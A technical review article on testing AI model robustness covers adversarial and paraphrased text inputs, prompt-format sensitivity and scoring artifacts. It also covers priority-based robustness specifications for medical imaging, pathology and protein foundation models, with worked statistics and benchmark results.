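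The team created 10,093 altered inputs from 1,332 test items, using one model, Jev, to find edits that caused errors. Most methods changed letters, words or whole sentences, and some altered sensor readings. The team then gave the same inputs to five other models.

An altered item passed the label check only if two outside language models both gave the reference answer without seeing it. Of the items a model originally answered correctly, the table shows the percentage for which it got at least one altered version wrong.

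| | Jev | KEV | AutoTrust | OpenJEV | Bosun | Liquid D1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All edits | 69.7 | 49.1 | 48.8 | 45.4 | 38.9 | 51.9 |
| Edits that pass the check | 36.6 | 20.0 | 12.5 | 12.8 | 22.5 | 19.5 |

Bosun looked like the most robust of the six before the check and the second least robust after it. The largest falls came on tasks where small words matter. In one of these tasks, the model must choose the relevant passage from texts that differ in what they negate, and Jev's rate fell from 98.0% to 20.4%. One method that replaces words with similar ones succeeded on 95.9% of these items before the check and 4.1% after it.

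The checked figures are probably somewhat too low, for two reasons. First, items with no valid edit stay in the total. On a set of 3,932 altered inputs that passed the check, Jev's rate was 42.9% instead of 36.6%. Second, the check removes any edit that confuses an outside model, even if a person would still see the right answer. It also removes items that an outside model would have got wrong without any edit. This could explain part of the fall from 85.9% to 19.7% on a task about the direction of a market price.

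Searching for damaging edits also produces far more failures than ordinary rewording. On film reviews, attacks that passed the check succeeded against Jev on 70.4% of items, while up to four paraphrases of each review caused a checked failure on only 1.0%. The most effective attack sent Jev an average of 5,756 requests per item. The 70.4% is therefore relevant to a system such as a spam filter, where senders can keep trying, while the 1.0% is a better guide for a system whose users have no reason to mislead it.

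Lan and colleagues built a smaller final set of 141 edits that had caused errors in several models, and people reviewed every edit. All 24 models not used in the selection also made errors on this set. Selecting edits this way makes the set useful for comparing models, but its failure rates do not estimate how often ordinary edits cause errors.

### Early evidence on prompt formats

Language models that follow written instructions add another source of variation, the *prompt* in which the tester presents each question. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) specifies this variation precisely, with a grammar of equivalent formats. Each field in a prompt has a name such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a place for the text. The grammar can change the separators, the capitalization, the gaps between fields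 and the labels of answer options, but not the words. For example, with eight separators, three capitalization styles and six kinds of gap, a two-field prompt has 144 formats if both fields use the same separator and capitalization.

The measure was the *spread*, the accuracy of the best format minus that of the worst. On one task, LLaMA-2-13B had a spread of 76 percentage points. Across all tasks and models, the median spread was 7.5 points with ten random formats per task. GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Changing the format could also reverse which model did better. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points in one format, the other led by at least 2 points in a different format about 14% of the time.

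A specification that limits the spread in accuracy between formats must also fix the number of formats tested. If accuracy is normally distributed across formats with a standard deviation of 2 points, the expected spread for the same model is about 6 points with ten formats and 10 points with a hundred.

### Scoring errors that look like sensitivity

Some of this apparent sensitivity came from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. The conventional method for scoring multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options. This can miss a correct answer given in an unexpected form. The study also used a second language model to read each response and decide whether it was correct.

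On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of the small model Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under the conventional method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a model judged the answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores, but 12 scores with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points, so the range was probably 1.7.) On mathematics problems, where the conventional method already recognised equivalent expressions, the two methods agreed closely.

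Other tests had similar results. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) compares four models on seven tasks, using five ways of requesting the answer, and reports that differences in accuracy depended strongly on whether software could extract an answer. In *JudgeSense* (2026), a model that judged relevance produced unusable output 32.7% of the time with one template and 12.2% with the other, so the difference between its verdicts was not evidence of sensitivity to wording.

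Unusable output is still a failure if a product's software has to read the answer. A specification should count it separately, because a stricter output format can fix it without changing how the model understands questions.

A model can also give different answers to the same prompt. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review scientific papers, measures this by running the original prompts twice. On one measure of finding critical flaws, the correlation was 0.70 between results from the original and paraphrased prompts, and 0.68 between the two runs of the original prompts. The paraphrase therefore had no detectable effect on that measure.

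### Whether robustness follows from accuracy

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that a model becomes robust to rewording once it masters a task, so researchers need not study robustness separately. They tested nine open models on 100 questions from each of six datasets. Each question appeared in 24 configurations, which combined two paraphrases, two numbers of worked examples, three kinds of formatting noise and two settings for output randomness. They counted a model as robust on a question only if all 24 answers agreed.

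Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness. On film reviews, where the models were 95% to 97% accurate, they were robust on 81% to 94% of questions. A model with 97% accuracy that made its errors at random would answer only 48% of questions correctly in all 24 configurations. But beating that baseline is weak evidence, because any model whose errors cluster on a few hard questions would do so.

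Some of their results also count against the conclusion. Two models from the same family differed by one point in accuracy on a reading task but were robust on 78% and 56% of its questions. In a separate benchmark they cite, the model with the lowest accuracy on questions about financial tables (4%) had the highest robustness score (63%). That benchmark measures how much scores vary, so a model that is always wrong counts as perfectly robust.

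Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also conclude that different perturbations act as interchangeable noise, because the kind of perturbation explained at most 0.5% of the variance in correctness. But most of that variance comes from some questions being harder than others, so a small share can still reflect a noticeable difference in accuracy. On the dataset where the share was 0.5%, average accuracy was 73%, and a 6-point gap between two equally common prompt variants would explain that much of the variance.

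Romanou and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on six multiple-choice benchmarks. For each kind of edit, they measured the accuracy lost to the most damaging edit and averaged it over the benchmarks. The table gives the average loss in percentage points for four of the models.

| Model | Typos and other word-level edits | Added spaces, quotes or line breaks | Added context | Paraphrase |
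|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These kinds of edit are not interchangeable, and the most damaging kind differs between models. Invalid edits cannot explain the losses, since 99.8% of the edits in a checked sample kept all the crucial information. A single edit changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Letting Claude reason step by step reduced its average loss under three damaging word-level edits only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

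Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of edits. The 24 configurations included tabs, random strings and paraphrases but no typos, which were among the most damaging edits in *Brittlebench*. The choice of measure also contributes. Romanou and colleagues divide the variance in correctness between differences in difficulty across questions and differences in how a model does on the same question when its wording changes. Wording accounted for about half the variance in most open models and over a quarter in the commercial ones. The table applies both measures to two invented models.

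| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions right in every wording | 80% | 96% |
| Questions right in half the wordings | 20% | 4% |
| Average accuracy | 90% | 98% |
| Questions with consistent answers | 80% | 96% |
| Share of variance due to wording | 56% | 51% |

Model B is far more consistent, which supports Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, yet the share of its variance due to wording has barely fallen. A product specification should therefore limit the percentage of questions whose answers change, because wording can account for a large share of the variance even when very few answers change.

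Evidence from training suggests that accuracy and robustness are at least partly separate. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) found that two ways of combining what a model learns from different wordings nearly halved how much results on individual questions varied with wording, with little effect on overall accuracy. On average, 54% of the variation came from particular combinations of wording and question. A wording that helped with one question could hurt with another, and few wordings were consistently best or worst.

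Such effects cancel out in an average. In Hua and colleagues' study, people checked the answers to 300 questions, each in 12 wordings. For 27% of the questions, at least one wording changed whether the answer was right, even though average accuracy was stable. A stable average is enough to rank models, but a user usually asks a question in only one wording. Sensitivity to wording matters most where one wrong answer can do harm, as in the clinical uses that *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) examines.

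### What remains open for current models

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 date from 2025, and newer models may handle typos better. Romanou and colleagues also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and ran each test only once, so some of the instability they attribute to wording may be random variation between runs. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested no closed models.

*Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) reports how often each model gave the same reading of a symbol's direction on an eye chart under two prompts. The results, from July 2026, show large differences between products on this one narrow task.

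| Model | Fast mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 100% | 100% |
| GPT | 92% | 100% |
| Grok | 42% | 100% |
| Gemini | 75% | 50% |

Longer reasoning removed Grok's sensitivity but did not help Gemini. These percentages all match whole numbers of charts out of 12, so the sample was probably small.

The effect of rewording may also depend on the kind of question. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) compares factual questions with questions about beliefs to separate general sensitivity to prompts from instability specific to opinions. Opinions have no correct answer, so accuracy cannot be used to judge their robustness.

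Researchers could test the dispute directly by giving current models easy and hard tasks with typos, paraphrases and format changes, running every unchanged prompt more than once, and having people check a sample of the edits and scores. If robustness follows from mastery, typos should barely lower a model's scores on tasks it nearly always gets right.

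## Medical models: specifications built from clinical priorities

Developers of medical AI increasingly build on *foundation models*, large models trained on broad data that can perform many tasks. One model may answer patients' questions, summarise records and describe scans, and each task has its own perturbations. No developer can test them all, so someone has to decide which matter most.

In *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) propose a written list of priorities for each task. They first examined over 50 biomedical foundation models to see what evidence of robustness the developers had given.

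| Evidence | Share of models |
|---|---|
| None | 31.4% |
| Consistent results across several datasets | 33.3% |
| Tests on data from external sites | 9.8% |
| Tests on shifted data | 5.9% |
| Tests on synthetic data | 3.9% |

These shares all match whole numbers out of 51, so the 9.8% is probably five models. The most common evidence, consistent results across datasets, is weak because it is generally unclear how the datasets are related. For example, two collections of chest X-rays may come from different countries but the same make of machine, in which case similar scores on both would not show how well a model works with other makes.

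### Distance bounds and realistic faults

Xian and colleagues contrast two ways of choosing which perturbations to test. A *threat-based* test allows any change within a distance bound, such as a maximum number of edited characters in a patient's record or a maximum L2 distance in a brain scan. A *priority-based* test uses faults that people expect in practice, such as misspelled medical terms or common scanner artifacts. The table gives examples of where the two overlap.

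| Change | Within a small distance bound? | Realistic fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Random letters inserted into a patient's record | Yes | Rarely |
| "Hypertension" misspelled as "hypertensoin" | Yes | Yes |
| A drug's brand name instead of its generic name | Usually not | Yes |
| Faint random noise in an MRI scan | Yes | Yes |
| Ghost copies of a moving body part in an MRI scan | Usually not | Yes |

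Only the misspelling and the faint noise belong in both kinds of test. A threat-based test can consist mostly of changes like the random letters and never include a ghost image. For efficiency, Xian and colleagues therefore consider it enough to test the faults that people commonly expect. This is reasonable only where nobody is trying to mislead the model, as a patient making a false insurance claim might.

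Neither approach guarantees that a change preserves the label. Two edits turn "hypertension" into "hypotension", which reverses the diagnosis, and a tired doctor could easily make that mistake. The system's best response may be to ask which one the doctor meant, so a specification should treat such errors separately from harmless misspellings.

### The list for an MRI reporting assistant

Xian and colleagues give two example lists, one for a chatbot that handles requests for non-prescription medicines and one for a "copilot" that drafts radiology reports from MRI scans. The table covers all ten lines of the MRI list and what each leaves unspecified.

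| Scenario | Left open |
|---|---|
| Up to 15 turns of conversation, comparing up to five images | How much quality may fall by the last turn |
| Scanners from the top four vendors | Which vendors, scanner models and software |
| Acquisition mode, contrast, cropping or masking, resolution | The range of each |
| Common imaging artifacts; may refuse if image quality is too low | Which artifacts, how strong, and how low is too low |
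| Major organs and body sections; may refuse if the images do not resemble human anatomy | Which organs |
| Specialised vocabulary; spatial relations in the body; the order in which signs of disease appear (three lines) | How to score an error |
| Paraphrases and typos in the prompt | How many, and who writes them |
| Off-topic requests and non-MRI images | The expected response |

No line specifies a dataset, a metric or a pass mark. The wording on refusal is also loose, because a copilot that "may refuse" a scan of very low quality passes whether it refuses or drafts a report from an unreadable image. The chatbot list is stricter about prescription drugs, since it requires the chatbot to refuse requests for them. Xian and colleagues intend each line to be convertible into a few quantitative tests, but testers still have to supply the details.

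### Turning one line into a complete test

The line on scanner vendors could become the following test for brain scans. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| What varies | Vendor A, B, C or D, with named scanner models and software versions |
| What stays the same | Body part, magnetic field strength, type of scan, mix of findings |
| Data | For each vendor, 400 scans with one important finding, such as a bleed or a tumour, and 400 without, from at least five hospitals |
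| Metric | Missed findings and false findings, as judged by two radiologists |
| Pass mark | For every vendor, at most 29 missed findings in 400 and false findings in at most 20 of the other 400 scans |
| Refusal | Right only if both radiologists also consider the scan unreadable; any other refusal counts as an error |

Without a limit on false findings, a copilot could pass by reporting a bleed and a tumour in every patient. The limit of 29 allows for sampling error, so a copilot that misses 10% of findings with one vendor's scanners would stay within it less than 4% of the time. Each vendor needs its own pass mark because an average can hide a high miss rate with one vendor. A copilot that misses 4% of findings with three vendors' scanners and 20% with the fourth's would average 8%.

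However, passing four times is harder than passing once. A copilot that misses 7% of findings with every vendor would stay within all four missed-finding limits only about 15% of the time, while one that misses 5% would stay within them about 92% of the time. A developer therefore needs either a copilot that is clearly better than the stated minimum or a larger test.

In a supplement, Xian and colleagues suggest scoring reports by their overlap with a reference report, but simple word overlap barely distinguishes "no sign of bleeding" from "sign of bleeding". They also mention RadGraph F1, a more specialised score that compares the medical terms in two reports and the relations between those terms. Having radiologists count missed findings is more expensive but measures the harm directly.

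Choosing the data is also difficult because, as in the tuberculosis study, the sets may differ in more than the factor under test. For example, hospitals with vendor A's scanners may treat sicker patients. Scanning the same people on all four machines would give minimal pairs, but a patient with a fresh bleed cannot travel to four hospitals. Healthy volunteers can, but their scans mainly reveal false findings, not missed ones. The tester therefore needs both a small set of volunteers and the large separate sets.

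The specification should also cover a fifth vendor. Scan files normally record the manufacturer, so software can recognise an unlisted scanner and warn the radiologist that nobody has tested the copilot on it.

### Synthetic artifacts and real hospitals

Testers can synthesise some of the faults on the MRI list. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 40 perturbations, 28 of them specific to medical images, including ghosting and uneven brightness in MRI scans. Of five models that answered questions about the images, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest accuracy on the originals, 67.0%, but lost 36.1 percentage points on the altered versions. MedGemma, a medical model, lost only 3.1 points.

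Cui and colleagues set five severity levels by structural similarity (SSIM), from at least 0.90 at the mildest to between 0.50 and 0.59 at the strongest. Perturbations with the same SSIM can differ in clinical harm. A small shadow over a tumour can hide it while barely changing the image as a whole, whereas a large change in contrast may hide nothing important.

Differences between hospitals are harder to synthesise because several causes act at once. Pathology laboratories cut tissue, stain it and scan the slides in slightly different ways, which leaves a visible signature. In *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) created PathoROB, a benchmark that takes this perturbation from real slides. *Nature Communications* published the study in June 2026. PathoROB's four datasets cover 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres, and the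 benchmark compares sets of slides from different hospitals.

PathoROB takes equal numbers of small image patches for every combination of class and hospital, so a model that recognises only the hospital would score 50% at detecting tumours. If one hospital instead supplied 90% of the tumour images and another supplied 90% of the normal ones, the same model would appear to detect tumours with 90% accuracy. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) give the patch numbers for three of the datasets in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*.

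| Dataset | Biological classes | Hospitals or cohorts | Patches per combination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon (lymph nodes) | 2 | 2 | 5,100 | 20,400 |
| TCGA 4×4 (cancer types) | 4 | 4 | 360 | 5,760 |
| Tolkach ESCA (oesophagus) | 6 | 3 | 500 | 9,000 |

### The robustness index

A pathology foundation model turns each patch into a vector, and other software uses the vectors to make a diagnosis. PathoROB's *robustness index* measures whether patches with similar vectors share their biology or their hospital:

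1. For each patch, find the k patches with the most similar vectors, leaving out patches from the same slide.
2. Count the neighbours of the same class from a different hospital (B, for biology).
3. Count the neighbours of a different class from the same hospital (H, for hospital).
4. Add up both counts over all patches and calculate ΣB / (ΣB + ΣH).

The index ignores neighbours that share both class and hospital, or neither, because they don't show which of the two made them close. Suppose a patch has 11 neighbours, of which seven share both, three share only the class and one shares only the hospital. The patch adds 3 to ΣB and 1 to ΣH, and if all patches were like it, the index would be 0.75. An index of 1 means that all the counted neighbours share only the biological class, and 0 means that they all share only the hospital.

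*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) used an earlier version, which divided the number of neighbours of the same class by the number from the same hospital. For the patch above, this gives 10/8, or 1.25. The seven neighbours that share both the patch's class and its hospital appear in both counts and pull the ratio towards 1, which makes models look more alike than they are.

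The value of k also affects the result. For each model, PathoROB finds the k at which the neighbours best predict the biological class, then uses the median of these values for all models.

### What PathoROB found

Kömen and colleagues found robustness deficits in all 20 models they tested. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute that led the work, the models' vectors revealed which hospital an image came from with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one case, a diagnostic model labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital the model associated with healthy tissue. Larger models trained on more varied data did best, as did models that combine images with text. Corrections applied after training reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

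Grisi and colleagues calculated the index for their own selection of 20 models, and on Camelyon it ranged from 0.009 for Phikon to 0.842 for GenBio-PathFM. Yet a patch's nearest neighbours in Phikon's embedding space still predicted whether it contained a tumour with 95.5% accuracy, since most of them shared both its class and its hospital. An accuracy test on balanced data would therefore miss the weakness, which becomes dangerous when someone trains a diagnostic model on unbalanced data. PathoROB simulates this by training simple classifiers on sets in which class and hospital increasingly coincide, then testing them on balanced sets. Models with a higher index lost less accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.92 across the three datasets.

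The index has a flaw that matters for comparisons. On Camelyon, between 9.6% and 46.3% of patches had any informative neighbours, depending on the model, so each model's index describes a different group of patches. Grisi and colleagues instead search outwards from every patch until they find five neighbours of each informative kind, and calculate

margin = (d_H − d_B) / (d_H + d_B)

where d_B and d_H are the average distances to the five nearest patches that share only the class and only the hospital. A negative margin means that the hospital outweighs the biology. The median margins ranked the models much as the index did, with a correlation of 0.95, but the individual margins also revealed how many patches were at risk. Virchow2 and CONCH both had a median of 0.20, while the share of patches with a margin of zero or less was 12.9% for Virchow2 and 22.5% for CONCH.

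Neither measure has a set passing score, and an average can hide a serious weakness. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, report an average index of 0.469 for Phikon-v2 across three datasets. The model scored 0.619 and 0.768 on two of them, but 0.019 on Camelyon. Their additional training raised the Camelyon score to 0.702 without using data from the Camelyon hospitals. Across ten models, the average index rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and overall performance on other tasks did not fall.

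### Separating the scanner from the hospital

Hospitals differ in several ways at once, but a buyer who wants to replace a scanner needs to know the effect of the scanner alone. Filiot and colleagues found that Phikon-v2 placed patches from three of the five Camelyon hospitals, which all use the same scanner, in a single cluster. The other two hospitals each use a different scanner, and each formed its own cluster. This suggests that the scanner matters more than the other differences, but with only two such hospitals, unusual staining there could also explain the result.

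Minimal pairs are much easier to obtain in pathology than in MRI because the same glass slide can be scanned on every scanner, which is impractical for a patient with a bleed. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* describes controlled staining and scanning experiments on soft-tissue tumours with seven models. Several foundation models were encouragingly robust, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied staining. A specification can call for a benchmark like PathoROB to test whether differences between hospitals affect a model, followed by rescanning slides to investigate the cause.

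### Laboratory errors in protein data

Priority lists can cover biological research as well as clinical care. In *Bio-Foundation Models Are Not Yet Robust* (ICML 2026), Duan and Zhang tested 11 models on seven datasets in 2,128 experiments. Their perturbations imitate faults in laboratory data, such as small errors in atom positions, missing parts of a protein and wrongly named *residues*, the building blocks of proteins.

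ESM-3, which relies on the sequence of residues, collapsed when the names were wrong, while ProNet, which relies on the protein's shape, stayed stable. Both collapsed when the errors in atom positions were large. Anyone writing a specification for a protein model therefore has to consider which parts of the data the model uses.

Accuracy in predicting enzyme function fell by 6% to 15% for GearNet, which uses protein structure, but changed little for BLAST, a conventional tool that compares sequences. Duan and Zhang conclude that foundation models are more brittle than conventional tools, but BLAST does not read atom positions, so errors in them cannot affect it. A fairer comparison would use faults that alter the data both tools read.

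They also varied the settings that determine which parts of a protein GearNet treats as neighbours. In the worst case, changing 1% of these connections reduced its score from about 0.7 to 0.1. A developer can prevent this failure by keeping the settings fixed, so this perturbation belongs in a specification only if users can change them.

The results for CryoDRGN, which reconstructs a molecule's shape from many noisy microscope images, show how much threats and priorities can differ. The table gives the reconstruction's resolution in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), where lower is better.

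| Severity | Adversarial noise | Blur | Rotation | Sideways shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 3 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.73 | 7.20 |
| 5 | 3.50 | 8.61 | 4.57 | 64.66 |

Adversarial noise had no effect on CryoDRGN's resolution, but a large sideways shift ruined the reconstruction. Duan and Zhang's description of the model as surprisingly robust is therefore true for the noise but not for the shift. A threat-based test alone would have missed the model's failure on badly centred images.

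### Failures that nobody listed

The main objection to a priority list is that it omits what its writers did not foresee, as any top-down list does. A doctor asked to list the faults of tissue slides might mention folds and air bubbles but not the hospital's signature, because it rarely misleads a person. PathoROB has the same limitation. Grisi and colleagues acknowledge that their margin cannot identify a misleading factor unless someone has already labelled it. A distance bound would not cover these omissions either, because small changes to pixel values will not turn one laboratory's staining into another's.

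The argument for setting priorities is that testing budgets are finite. The vendor test above needs 3,200 scans. If two radiologists each spend ten minutes on every scan, this one item on the MRI list takes over 1,000 hours of their combined time. Without priorities, a developer would spread the same hours over so many conditions that no result would be precise enough to support a decision. Xian and colleagues also expect the lists to change as models gain abilities and risk assessments are updated, and they want to link the lists to incident reports so that failures in use lead to new tests.

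Incident reports, like other field data, omit failures that nobody notices. When someone does report a missed tumour, it can look like an ordinary difficult case, and nobody will connect it to a scanner update unless the report lists the scanner and its software version. Hospitals should therefore record both with every reported error.

A developer can also reserve part of the budget for cases that nobody has selected, such as the next 500 patients at a hospital that contributed no training data. If the model makes clearly more errors on these patients than in the listed tests, and the patients are not simply harder to diagnose, the list is missing something, although this test does not identify the cause of the extra errors.
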